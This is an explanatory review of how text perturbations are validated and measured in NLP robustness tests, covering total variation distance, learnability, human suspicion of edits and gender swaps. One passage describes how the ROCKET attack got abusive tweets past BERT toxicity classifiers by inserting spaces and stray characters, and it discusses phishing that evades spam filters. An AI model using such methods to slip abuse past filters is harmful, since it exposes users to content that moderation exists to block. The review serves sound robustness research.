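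Researchers can also ask annotators more than one question about the same item, which shows how much the choice of question matters. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They altered solutions in three ways that should not affect correctness: adding steps that restate earlier ones, reordering steps that do not depend on each other, and inserting confident phrases such as "clearly". Three annotators, who were not told which kind of edit had been made, checked whether 500 altered solutions kept the same final answer and whether the reasoning was still coherent.

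| Edit | Same final answer | Reasoning still valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added restatements | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Reordering made solutions invalid most often, mainly because the program that identified dependencies between steps sometimes made mistakes, so a step could appear before the result it relied on. Almost half of the invalid reorderings still ended in the right answer, so checking only the final answers would have missed them. They are still invalid items for testing a model that scores steps, because a solution whose steps no longer follow from one another deserves a lower score.

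Shihab and colleagues removed the solutions that the annotators rejected, but the annotators read only 500 of about 5,000. The unread solutions could contain a similar share of broken reorderings.

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of 381 perturbed programming tasks from the 38,692 they had produced with 34 kinds of edit from two existing toolkits. They judged that edits from ReCode, a toolkit made for code, generally kept the meaning and stayed readable. Edits from OpenAttack, a toolkit made for ordinary text, sometimes made the task description less coherent, especially when they replaced words with synonyms or altered characters. One OpenAttack edit replaced the Latin letter "e" with a Cyrillic lookalike, which can cause problems when software displays or interprets the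 text.

Liu and colleagues chose a sample large enough to estimate a percentage to within five points, but they report their verdict only in words. Even with a percentage, the sample would be too small to judge any single edit well, because its 381 items are spread over 34 edits, or about 11 each. If an edit ruins a fifth of its items, a sample of 11 would show no failures about 9% of the time.

### What each kind of check misses

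Showing people the original next to the altered text makes small changes easy to find, and Morris and colleagues also highlighted the characters that differed. But it gives readers information the model does not receive. Anyone who has just read the original can decode a mangled word or supply a missing "to", so side-by-side comparison may make typos and deletions look more harmless than they are. Readers who see only the altered text lack this advantage, but their labels still include ordinary errors, so the tester also needs labels for unaltered texts, which Dyrmishi and colleagues collected.

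The wording of the question also has a large effect. Morris and colleagues hired their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which offers a ready-made form asking how similar two texts are. They criticise this wording for giving synonym attacks overly favourable ratings. But raters often disagreed even on the clearer question that Morris and colleagues used instead. Ten people rated each text, and on average only about five of them chose the most common of the five options, so a study that uses one or two raters per text may get quite different results.

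Embedding similarity can be measured without human raters. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are, and it equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. Romanou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.962 between their original and perturbed questions, which they took as further evidence that the perturbations preserve meaning.

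An average of that kind cannot reveal rare failures, because five ruined questions among thousands barely change it. A high value also does not guarantee that a particular text is sound. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts, so many embedding models place them close together. The attacks that Morris and colleagues studied use special word embeddings that push antonyms apart. The scale also varies between models. Morris and colleagues based their threshold of 0.98 on human ratings of texts compared by one version of BERT, so it cannot be used to judge whether 0.962 from another model is high enough.

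Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, usually as a share of the text's length. It does not measure changes in meaning. "He is now guilty" becomes "He is not guilty" with one substitution in 16 characters, a distance of about 0.06. The language models' rewrites for Tran had a median distance of up to 0.52, although the judge rated many of them equivalent to the original.

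Tran nevertheless combines edit distance with a language-model judge, because a judge can score highly by approving texts that have hardly changed. A verdict that two texts are equivalent means more when the edit distance between them is large. Embedding similarity would work less well for this purpose, since it tends to rise and fall with the judge's verdicts. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57, where 1 would mean that they put all pairs in the same order. For edit distance it was −0.37. Tran describes this as nearly independent, which understates the relationship, since the judge was noticeably less likely to approve texts that had changed more.

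The combination guards against empty approvals but cannot detect when a judge wrongly approves a heavily altered text. This may have happened in one of Tran's examples, where the judge marked "What is the capital of France" and a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as having the same meaning.

Judges can also share the weaknesses of the models under test. GPT-5 judged Brittlebench's edits and was also one of the models tested on the benchmark. If it misses the loss of a small word when it answers a question, it may miss the same loss when it judges an edit. In the separate check of paraphrases, GPT-4o graded its own rewrites. Three people also graded them, and about 98% of their scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o's score matched the rounded human average in 83% of cases, but the rank correlation was only 0.45. When nearly every item gets a high score, a judge can often match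 people's scores without being good at telling better paraphrases from worse ones.

A tester can measure a judge's errors by giving it texts whose status people have already established, including enough damaged ones to show how many it misses. This yields estimates of *s* and *f*, from which the tester can calculate the true preservation rate:

*q* = (measured score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

The correction works best when damage is common. If an edit ruins 1% of texts, a judge that catches every ruined text but also rejects 1% of the sound ones will report about twice the true failure rate. For edits as mild as typos, it is worth having people read every item the judge rejects and a random sample of those it accepts.

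## Whether perturbed text can be told from clean text

An accuracy test can be useless even if every perturbed text keeps its label, because an edit may leave the distribution of texts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues excluded gender swaps on the grounds that nobody can detect them, but whether an edit is detectable depends on the observer.

### Three observers

Whether perturbed text can be told from clean text depends on whether the observer is a human reader, the model under test, or an ideal classifier that has access to how common every possible text is among clean and among perturbed texts. If a program replaces the Latin letter "e" with its Cyrillic lookalike, a reader notices nothing, but the model receives a different character, and the ideal classifier can identify the text as perturbed with near certainty. If the program swaps capital and small letters, so that a review reads "tHE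 FOOD WAS GREAT", every reader notices, but the edit cannot affect a model that converts its input to lower case before processing it.

Perturbed text is also easier to detect when the observer has the original. Morris and colleagues remark that two different texts, unlike two images, are never entirely indistinguishable. Except for lookalike letters, this is true for a reader who can compare both versions. Someone who reads only the review that says "Skip the films" has little reason to suspect that a program added the "s". The model in an accuracy test also receives each text without its original, so the relevant task is to classify a single text as clean or perturbed.

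### What an ideal classifier could achieve

Let *P*(*t*) be the share of clean texts that consist of exactly the text *t*, and *Q*(*t*) the share of perturbed texts that do. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*t*) − *Q*(*t*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if every text is equally common in both groups and 1 if no text occurs in both. There is an equivalent definition in words. Take any property that a text can have, such as containing "!!", and compare how common it is among clean and among perturbed texts. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any property produces.

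Suppose that an observer receives clean and perturbed texts in equal numbers. The ideal classifier assigns each text to the group in which it is more common, so its accuracy is ½ Σ max(*P*(*t*), *Q*(*t*)). The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the difference between them. Summed over all texts, this gives an accuracy of

(1 + TV) / 2.

The ideal classifier is therefore right 50% of the time when TV is 0, 60% when TV is 0.2, and 100% when TV is 1.

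Nobody can calculate TV for real reviews or questions, because nobody knows how common every possible text is. But no observer can do better than the ideal classifier, so if an observer is right a share *a* of the time, TV is at least 2*a* − 1, apart from sampling error. Comparing how often a single property appears in clean and perturbed text also gives a minimum. If 40% of clean reviews and all perturbed ones contain doubled punctuation, TV is at least 0.6, so the ideal classifier is right at least 80% of the time.

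### Why an accuracy drop requires a change in the distribution

Zhang and colleagues do not derive their criterion from the accuracy drop, but the derivation is short. Let *c*(*t*) be 1 if the model answers the text *t* correctly and 0 if it does not. The model's expected accuracy on clean texts is Σ *P*(*t*)*c*(*t*). The tester scores each perturbed text against the label of its original. If the edit preserves labels, that is also the correct label of the perturbed text, so the expected accuracy on perturbed texts is Σ *Q*(*t*)*c*(*t*). The expected accuracy drop is the difference,

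Σ (*P*(*t*) − *Q*(*t*)) *c*(*t*).

If the edit leaves the distribution unchanged, *P*(*t*) equals *Q*(*t*) for every text, and the expected drop is zero for every model, however fragile. If the model's answers vary between attempts, *c*(*t*) becomes the probability of a correct answer and the result is the same. A particular sample may still show a small loss or gain by chance.

The proof assumes that each text has a single correct label. Some datasets break this assumption, for instance when two reviewers both write "It was fine" but one gives four stars and the other gives two. The result then holds only if the edit leaves the joint distribution of texts and labels unchanged.

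The same formula shows that the total variation distance (TV) between clean and perturbed text is the largest expected drop in accuracy that any model could have under a label-preserving edit. The sum reaches this maximum for a model that correctly answers every text that is more common among the clean texts than the perturbed ones and fails on all others. If TV is 0.03, no model will lose more than 3 points of accuracy on average, even if the edit changes many of its answers.

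A zero drop in accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Suppose the names Anna, Maria and Laura each appear in 100 of 300 otherwise similar questions, and the model does worse on questions about Laura. If a program changes Anna to Maria, Maria to Laura, and Laura to Anna, overall accuracy stays the same because each name still appears in 100 questions.

| Original name | New name | Correct before | Correct after |
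|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Maria | 90 | 90 |
| Maria | Laura | 90 | 60 |
| Laura | Anna | 60 | 90 |
| All questions | | 240 | 240 |

The model scores 80% both before and after the edit, but at least 30 answers changed from right to wrong when Maria became Laura, and at least 30 changed from wrong to right when Laura became Anna. A tester who compares the two answers to each question will find these flips, while one who compares only the averages will conclude that names make no difference.

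A test based on average accuracy therefore needs an edit that changes the distribution of texts, while a test that compares pairs, such as CheckList's exchange of place names, does not. When TV is zero, average accuracy cannot drop for any model, so a zero drop is uninformative. A zero drop when TV is large is evidence that the model copes with the edit, or at least that its losses and gains cancel out.

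### Why the formula *g*(*g*(*x*)) ≠ *x* is the wrong condition

Zhang and colleagues express their requirement as *g*(*g*(*x*)) ≠ *x*, and call a perturbation function that meets it "asymmetric". This rules out involutions, which are functions that undo themselves when applied twice. But being an involution or not doesn't determine whether anyone can tell a function's output from clean text.

Swapping upper and lower case is an involution. It turns "The food was great" into "tHE FOOD WAS GREAT", and applying it again restores the original. Hardly any clean review looks like the swapped text, so TV is close to 1 and the edit is easy to detect, even though it doesn't meet the formula's condition.

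Conversely, the cycle of names meets the condition, since applying it twice turns Anna into Laura, not back into Anna. But each name is as common after the edit as before, and the perturbed questions have the same distribution as the clean ones. This holds only if the names are interchangeable as well as equally common. If many of the texts are about Tolstoy's novel, for example, "Maria Karenina" reveals the edit.

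For any function whose effect can be reversed, the distribution stays the same exactly when each text is as common as the text it becomes:

*P*(*g*(*x*)) = *P*(*x*) for every *x*.

Exchanging letter case violates this equation because it turns common texts into rare ones. The cycle of names satisfies it. The formula that Zhang and colleagues chose reflects the fact that swapping two words may leave the overall mix of texts unchanged, but this happens only if both words were equally common in the same contexts. Gender words do not always meet this condition, so even swaps between them need to be checked against actual texts.

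The formula also works poorly for random edits. Zhang and colleagues include a function that shuffles words, and its output varies between runs. If every order is equally likely, shuffling "Great food" twice restores the original half the time. This rate doesn't measure how easily anyone could detect shuffled reviews in general.

An accuracy test requires the perturbation to change the distribution of the text, so the total variation distance (TV) between clean and perturbed text must be greater than 0. A larger TV is better because TV limits how much accuracy can drop. This condition applies to both random and fixed edits, and whether it is met depends on the texts as well as the function. The same edit may leave a clear trace in news articles but none in chat messages.

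Doubled punctuation, which Zhang and colleagues dropped from their Yelp analysis, also satisfies their formula. It turns "!" into "!!" and then into "!!!!", so applying it twice never restores a text that has punctuation. But it violates their separate assumption that clean texts do not already have the feature. When they trained models to detect each edit, the Yelp results for this one differed substantially from those for the other edits.

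This assumption is stricter than an accuracy test requires. If no clean text has the feature and every perturbed text does, TV is 1. If a share *r* of clean texts already has it, the gap for that feature is 1 − *r*. In the earlier example, *r* was 0.4 and the gap was 0.6, so the comparison was still possible, but the ten-point loss appeared as a drop of only six points.

Doubled punctuation may be easier to detect than the example "awesome!!" implies, because the function duplicates every punctuation mark and few reviewers write two commas in a row. An ideal classifier could use the doubled commas even where exclamation marks are no help. To measure the full effect of the edit, a tester can exclude reviews that already contain doubled marks and compare the rest with their perturbed versions. The result then applies only to reviewers who punctuate normally.

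### The demand that readers should not suspect an edit

Research on adversarial perturbations often requires the opposite. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says the edits must not be easy for people to notice. Because asking people is slow and expensive, researchers use automatic substitutes such as edit distance. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), objects to invalid words and broken syntax because people and grammar checkers can easily spot them. It accepts such edits only when the purpose is to make the attacked model more robust.

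Morris and colleagues replace the idea of an unnoticeable edit with non-suspicion, which requires that a text appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line, but a reader may suspect it because Shakespeare never used "gonna". The requirement depends on context, since a sentence that looks normal in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. It also doesn't always apply. People who download an illegally copied PDF may know that someone altered it to evade detection, but they don't care as long as they can read it.

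Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that such exceptions are common in security. They distinguish four uses of adversarial texts: revealing security problems, measuring robustness to varied input, explaining a model's decisions, and providing extra training data. Small, careful edits matter for training data. But someone trying to get an insult past a filter only needs to evade the filter and convey the insult, so the edits can be as messy as necessary. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize success, preserved meaning and few attempts over small edits and good grammar.

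The ROCKET attack imitates such people by inserting spaces ("foo lish" for "foolish") and stray characters, deleting, swapping or replacing letters, and adding distracting words. In tests on BERT classifiers, ROCKET succeeded 72.4% of the time on a collection of hateful and offensive tweets, with an average of 18.5 queries to the classifier, while TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time with 78.5 queries. Human annotators scored how well altered toxic messages kept their harmful meaning, and ROCKET averaged 1.98 out of 2 and TextFooler 0.87.

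These results support the argument in the case of abusive messages, where visible damage preserved the meaning better than synonyms meant to look natural. The support is weaker for spam, since ROCKET fooled the classifiers on only 1.1% and 6.5% of texts in two email collections. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news work better on their readers if they look natural. The language model used in place of human judges of fluency was also unreliable. It rated ROCKET's output as more fluent than that of the other attacks, although ROCKET damaged the grammar more. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from a lot of informal text.

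An attacker who does not care whether readers notice the edits may still have to evade detection by software. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) points out that programs can detect edits especially well when a fixed set of rules produced them, because a defender can reuse the rules. This affects attacks more than ordinary robustness tests, where a detectable edit is a problem only if the system under test removes it before the model receives the text.

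In response to Chen and colleagues, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give cases in which human readers do matter. A fake review must get past a website's filter without looking fake to customers, and a phishing email must evade a spam filter and still persuade its recipient. They also distinguish noticing an edit from being suspicious of it, since a reader may see that a letter is missing and attribute it to a human typing error.

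### How often readers detect edits

Morris and colleagues showed judges a mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by TextFooler, and asked which ones a computer had changed. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to 58.8% on the output of the stricter version of the attack. With equal numbers of real and altered reviews, these accuracies imply a TV of at least about 0.38 and 0.18. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a similar result for nine attacks. Their participants judged 60.3% of altered texts and 21.4% of originals to be computer-altered, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69.5%.

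Tonni and colleagues found much weaker detection. They collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews, almost all from crowd workers who saw one version of a review at a time. The scale ran from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion in the table, and the last column gives the accuracy this rule would achieve on equal numbers of original and altered reviews.

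| Kind of review | Rated 4 or 5 | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | – |
| Altered by GeneticAttack (synonyms) | 21% | 52% |
| Altered by TextFooler (synonyms) | 21% | 52% |
| Altered by a typo attack | 30% | 57% |
| Altered by BAE (words predicted to fit) | 35% | 59% |

Counting a rating of 3, "uncertain", as suspicion raises each accuracy by less than two points. Surprisingly, Tonni and colleagues' raters found typos more suspicious on average than TextFooler's clumsy synonyms. The paper suggests the opposite, using the example of a review in which "graced" has become "gaced". The typo attack could alter up to half the words in a review, and several typos may arouse suspicion where one would not.

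The results of the two studies that used TextFooler on film reviews differ by about 17 points, and neither study explains why. They used different judges, questions and altered texts. When Tonni and colleagues told a further group that most of the reviews were altered, the average suspicion rating rose from 2.05 to 2.42 for the originals and from 2.42 to 2.64 for the altered reviews, which narrowed the difference between them. Raters also often disagreed with each other. Of the 315 reviews that three people rated, only 43 received the same rating from all three.

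### Which purpose calls for which demand

| Purpose | What an observer should be able to tell |
|---|---|
| Measure a drop in average accuracy | An ideal classifier must be able to tell perturbed texts from clean ones. |
| Compare the answers to two versions of a text | Nobody needs to be able to tell which version is perturbed. |
| Imitate phishing or fake reviews | Readers should not suspect the edit. |
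| Imitate abuse that evades a filter | Readers may notice the edit but must understand the message. |
| Measure how well a model learns to detect an edit | The model must be able to learn the difference from examples. |

Non-suspicion is the wrong requirement for everyday noise such as typos, because people often make visible typing errors. A test that kept only the errors readers overlook would leave out much of the input it was meant to represent.

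An attack on a spam filter may have to reduce the filter's accuracy without making readers suspicious. These two demands are compatible because they concern different observers. In the experiment by Tonni and colleagues, TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 16.0%. If its edits preserved every label, an observer who knew the correct labels could run BERT on each review and guess "clean" when BERT was right and "altered" when it was wrong. This rule would be correct for 90.9% of the clean reviews and 84% of the altered ones, or about 87% overall, so the ideal classifier must do at least as well. If the edits changed a few labels, the figure would be a few points lower. The human raters, who had only the text, were correct 52% of the time.

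## Measuring whether a model can learn to spot a perturbation

Human readers often miss edits that an ideal classifier would detect, but how well either detects them is weak evidence about the model under test. Zhang and colleagues measure the model's own ability as learnability, which is how well it learns to identify a perturbation from a small amount of evidence. They expected a model to be least robust to the perturbations it learns to identify most easily.

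The procedure trains the model on a task that has nothing to do with the content of the texts:

1. Give every text in the training and test sets a new label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. Perturb each training text labelled 1 with probability *p*, and leave the texts labelled 0 alone.
3. Train the model to predict the random labels.
4. Take the test texts labelled 1, and subtract the model's accuracy on their unperturbed versions from its accuracy on their perturbed versions.

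Suppose 1,000 test reviews have the label 1. If the trained model predicts 1 for 80 of them before the edit and 950 after it, learnability is 0.95 − 0.08 = 0.87. A model that has not learned to recognise the edit predicts 1 about equally often for both versions and scores about 0. The procedure never edits test texts labelled 0, so including an equal number of them would only halve the result.

### Why the labels have to be random

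Random labels make the edit the only systematic difference between perturbed and unperturbed texts, so a model can beat chance on new texts only by recognising the edit. Both groups contain about the same mix of opinions, topics and lengths. If 10,000 reviews were split at random into two groups, the share of favourable reviews would typically differ by about one percentage point. If a tester instead perturbed only the unfavourable reviews, the model could separate them from the favourable ones by recognising words such as "awful" and ignoring the edit.

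Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret learnability as an average treatment effect, which is the average difference a treatment makes to an outcome. Here the treatment is the edit, and the outcome is whether the model predicts the label 1. A tester can give the model the same text with and without the edit, whereas researchers in a medical trial have to compare different people because each patient either takes the drug or does not.

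This causal claim covers only a model trained on random labels, while robustness concerns a model trained on real ones. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that learnability causes fragility, and randomising the labels could not show this.

### What an ideal classifier would score

Zhang and colleagues do not connect learnability with total variation distance (TV), but the connection is simple. Let *S* be the set of texts for which a classifier predicts the label 1. Write *P*(*S*) for the share of clean texts that belong to this set and *Q*(*S*) for the share of perturbed texts that do. At *p* = 1, the classifier's accuracy is *Q*(*S*) on the perturbed texts labelled 1 and *P*(*S*) on their originals, so its learnability is

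*Q*(*S*) − *P*(*S*).

TV is the largest such gap. The ideal classifier reaches it by assigning each text to the group where that text is more common, so its learnability at *p* = 1 equals TV.

Apart from sampling error, no trained model can score higher than the total variation distance (TV). A learnability of 0.9 therefore shows that TV is at least 0.9, so testers can use learnability to check that an edit changes the distribution of texts. A low score does not show that TV is small, because the model may have failed to learn the difference.

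The ideal classifier would score the same at any smaller *p* above zero, because the training texts labelled 1 follow the mixture (1 − *p*)*P* + *pQ*, which is larger than *P* exactly where *Q* is larger than *P*, so the best predictions do not change. But a real model has to learn from examples, and in a training set of 20,000 texts, half of them labelled 1, only about 100 are perturbed when *p* is 0.01. If learnability is high at *p* = 1 but low at *p* = 0.01, the edit is detectable but the model needs many examples to learn it.

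Learnability at small *p* also depends on how the model labels clean text. At *p* = 0.01, 49.7% of the clean training texts have the label 1, so training provides almost no basis for choosing a clean text's label, even for a model that recognises every edit. If that model labels clean texts at random, it scores about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. At *p* = 1, no clean training text has the label 1, and the same model can score 1. Part of the rise in learnability therefore comes from the labels of the clean texts, not from better recognition of the edit.

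These calculations also explain why Zhang and colleagues needed edits that were absent from the clean data. In the earlier example, 40% of clean reviews already had doubled punctuation, so a model that relies on this feature can score at most 0.6 at *p* = 1. The problem is worse at small *p*. When *p* is 0.01, the feature occurs in 40% of the training texts labelled 0 and 40.6% of those labelled 1, so it barely helps predict the label. A feature that never occurs in clean text always indicates the label 1, however small *p* is. If the edit already occurs in clean text, low learnability could reflect the clean data rather than the model's sensitivity to the edit.

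### Combining eight values of *p*

Zhang and colleagues repeat the procedure for eight values of *p* and plot learnability against the logarithm of *p*. They call the area under the curve average learnability, though it can exceed 1 despite its name. For example, if *p* ran from 0.001 to 1 and the logarithm were base 10, the area could be as large as 3.

The logarithmic scale gives the interval from 0.001 to 0.01 as much weight as the interval from 0.1 to 1. On a linear scale, 90% of the width would lie between 0.1 and 1, where a model has plenty of perturbed examples. Differences between edits matter most when examples are scarce. At *p* = 1, Zhang and colleagues found that learnability hardly varied and did not predict robustness.

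### The original results

In the 2021 experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied eight perturbations to IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and pairs of questions from Quora. The four models were TextRNN, a network that processes a text word by word, and BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which their developers had first trained on large collections of text.

On IMDB, average learnability across the four models ranged from 1.361 for adding and removing spaces to 2.065 for replacing letters with digits. Substituting lookalike characters for letters also gave a high score. The models generally lost more accuracy to edits they learned more easily. Zhang and colleagues give more fragile models lower robustness scores, so the rank correlations between learnability and robustness were negative, at −0.643, −0.821 and −0.695 on the three datasets.

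The researchers report a statistically significant relationship, but the 32 combinations of four models and eight edits are not all independent observations, because results for the same edit are likely to be similar across models. With only eight independent observations, a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 in absolute value to pass the usual 5% test, and only one of the three correlations would.

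Learnability also correlated with how much data augmentation (adding perturbed texts to the training data) improved accuracy on perturbed texts, with coefficients of 0.756, 0.846 and 0.750. These correlations add less support than they seem to, because the possible gain depends on how much accuracy the perturbation removed. If a perturbation lowers accuracy from 90% to 70%, training on perturbed texts can recover about 20 points, but if accuracy falls only to 89%, it can recover about one. A measure that predicts the drop in accuracy will therefore tend to predict the gain too.

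### Why easily learned edits might do more harm

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model sensitive to an edit is more likely to use it as a spurious feature, meaning a cue unrelated to the right answer. This explanation is incomplete, because a model normally learns such a cue from training data in which it accompanies certain labels, and the clean data contained none of these edits. For example, a sentiment classifier that has never encountered leet spelling cannot have learned to associate it with bad reviews.

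A simpler possibility is that some edits change the model's internal representation of a text more than others. A large change would make perturbed texts easier to separate from clean ones and could also move them outside the range that the classifier handles well. The same change would then explain both the learnability and the drop in accuracy, without learnability causing the drop.

Severity could explain this pattern. In the sample sentence about a quiet demeanour, leet spelling altered nine of the twelve words, while the spacing function affected three. An edit that changes more of the text usually leaves more evidence of itself and does more damage. To separate the effects of severity and learnability, a tester would have to compare different edits at the same severity and the same edit at several severities.

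Each type of edit needs testing at more than one severity, because the edit that does more harm at one severity can do less at another. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted perturbed Wikipedia text, with higher scores meaning worse prediction. Clean text scored 3.9. Randomly replacing 5% of characters raised the score to 6.1, while randomly replacing 5% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, raised it to 4.8. At 50%, the order reversed, with scores of 6.7 for characters and 10.2 for tokens. The order also depended on the measure of harm. At both rates, replacing characters changed the text that GPT-2 generated more than replacing tokens did.

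Tokenization, the division of text into tokens, is another possible common cause. Zhang and colleagues point out that the two most learnable kinds of edit, leet spelling and lookalike characters, strongly affect this division, while spacing changes and doubled punctuation affect it less. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) found that replacing characters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting words at the same rate. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". Tokenizers that store whole words tend to be more vulnerable to such errors, because a single typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

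A model that treats every character as a token avoids this problem, and Tao and colleagues found that such a model was more robust to character noise even when trained the same way as the others. But tokenization was not the only factor, because removing an important word affected the model's representation more than respelling one, even when both edits changed the token sequence equally.

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of tokenization by leaving the text unchanged and giving models each character as a separate token. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 58.9% to 24.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. They did not measure learnability, but models should easily learn to recognise this input, since ordinary text rarely produces long runs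 of single-letter tokens. If so, a highly learnable change lowered the larger model's accuracy by only 2.6 points.

### Related measurements on large language models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the learnability procedure on large language models in 2025 or 2026. The original experiment covered only tasks with two possible labels, so it is unknown whether learnability predicts losses in performance on multiple-choice exams or free-text answers. A study of those tasks could still use the procedure's two random labels, but it would require training the model repeatedly, which may be expensive and is impossible for commercial models whose makers do not offer training.

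Lee and Lee (2026) report the closest recent measurements in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. Korean writing groups letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks, and a typing error can turn one valid syllable into another or leave a letter outside a block. Lee and Lee applied five kinds of typo to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions and tested four models with 2.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters.

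They measured detectability from the models' internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. A separation score compares the distance between the average states for clean and perturbed texts with the spread within each group. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses these states to predict whether a text contains typos. Its training data included clean and perturbed versions of the same 176 questions, so the probe could not use a question's subject to predict whether it contained typos. For each result, they tested the probe on a kind of typo absent from its training data.

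The table gives averages over the four models, with accuracy losses calculated from the published scores. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen perturbed text a higher typo score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Typo | Separation score | Probe AUROC | Accuracy loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces deleted | 0.009 | – | 0.2 |
| Final consonant of a syllable deleted | 0.052 | 0.89 | 3.8 |
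| Letter replaced by a keyboard neighbour | 0.058 | 0.90 | 3.3 |
| Letter repeated | 0.078 | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| Letters swapped within a syllable | 0.164 | 0.98 | 4.2 |

The least detectable typos were also the least harmful, and the most detectable were the most harmful, as Zhang and colleagues would predict, but the others do not fit this pattern. Repeated letters were easier to detect than deleted consonants but reduced accuracy by little more than a third as much. This is probably because repetition leaves the original syllable intact and adds a stray letter, which is conspicuous but removes no information. Deleting a consonant can turn *gam* into *ga*, another valid syllable, which leaves less evidence of an error and may change the word.

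Across all five typos, the rank correlation between separation score and accuracy loss is 0.6, but five observations are too few to establish a relationship. The correlation falls to 0.2 without deleted spaces, whose severity is measured as a share of spaces rather than syllables. Severity clearly affected both quantities. From the mildest to the most severe of five settings, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.79–0.85 to 0.98–1.00, depending on the model, while accuracy fell steadily. Pooling mild and severe typos could therefore produce a strong correlation even if detectability itself did not reduce accuracy.

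Lee and Lee also found that typos shifted a model's internal state in a similar direction whether it answered correctly or not. A large internal response may even come from processing that helps to repair the text. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) found that some attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text, respond to typos. Its method could not distinguish heads that help to correct typos from heads that typos disrupt.

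Recognising a perturbation can help a model overcome it. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character of the GSM8K problems, which lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 95.6% to 57.5%. When they told the model to remove the noise first, accuracy rose to 72.8%. With the model's reasoning mode switched off, one worked example of cleaning the text raised accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%.

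Warning a model about typos may not be enough if it has no space to write out the corrected text. When Lee and Lee warned models about possible typos but still required a one-letter answer, accuracy on the perturbed exam questions rose or fell by little more than a point. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model, but it also raised scores on clean questions, so better handling of typos cannot explain the whole gain.

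Varying the noise had an even larger effect in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when they inserted the same invisible character throughout, but only 2.2% when they drew from 256 different ones. They attribute the difference to more varied noise being harder to recognise and remove. Learning to identify one repeated character should be at least as easy as learning to identify 256, so the more learnable edit was probably less harmful here, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse.

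## Why swapping gender words fails as a robustness test, and when it works

A gender swap replaces each gendered word in a text with its counterpart, so "She thanked her father" becomes "He thanked his mother". Zhang and colleagues excluded the swap from their learnability experiment because they could not tell swapped text from ordinary text. A swapped sentence about a woman reads as an ordinary sentence about a man, without a visible error such as the typo "rarw". An accuracy drop after a gender swap is therefore hard to interpret, although the swap can show whether a model treats men and women differently.

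### What the swap does to averages

Suppose a collection contains 50 texts about men and 50 otherwise similar texts about women. A model answers correctly on all the texts about men and on 60% of the texts about women, so it gets 50 + 30 = 80 right. After the gender words are swapped, the model gets 30 of the texts that were originally about men right and all 50 of the texts that were originally about women. The score is still 80%, as it must be when an edit leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. But 40 answers flipped, 20 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

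Real collections are rarely balanced, and an imbalance produces a drop that is easy to misread. Let *m* be the share of texts about men, *h* the model's accuracy on texts about men, and *s* its accuracy on texts about women. If the texts are otherwise alike, the expected accuracy drop is

(2*m* − 1)(*h* − *s*).

The table applies this to the same model, with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.6.

| Texts about men | Score before | Score after | Accuracy drop, in points |
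|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 72% | 16 |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 30% | 72% | 88% | −16 |

Depending on the collection, the model appears fragile, perfectly robust, or better at handling swapped text than clean text.

Learnability has the same problem. In the collection where 70% of the texts are about men, the swap leaves 70% of the perturbed texts about women, compared with 30% of the clean ones. An ideal classifier that uses only the gender in each text does best by labelling every text about a woman as perturbed. At *p* = 1, its accuracy is 0.7 on the perturbed test texts and 0.3 on their originals, so its learnability is 0.4. That figure would be 0.8 if 90% of the texts were about men and 0 if half were, so it measures the collection's gender balance rather than the model. At small *p* the signal practically disappears, as it did for doubled punctuation.

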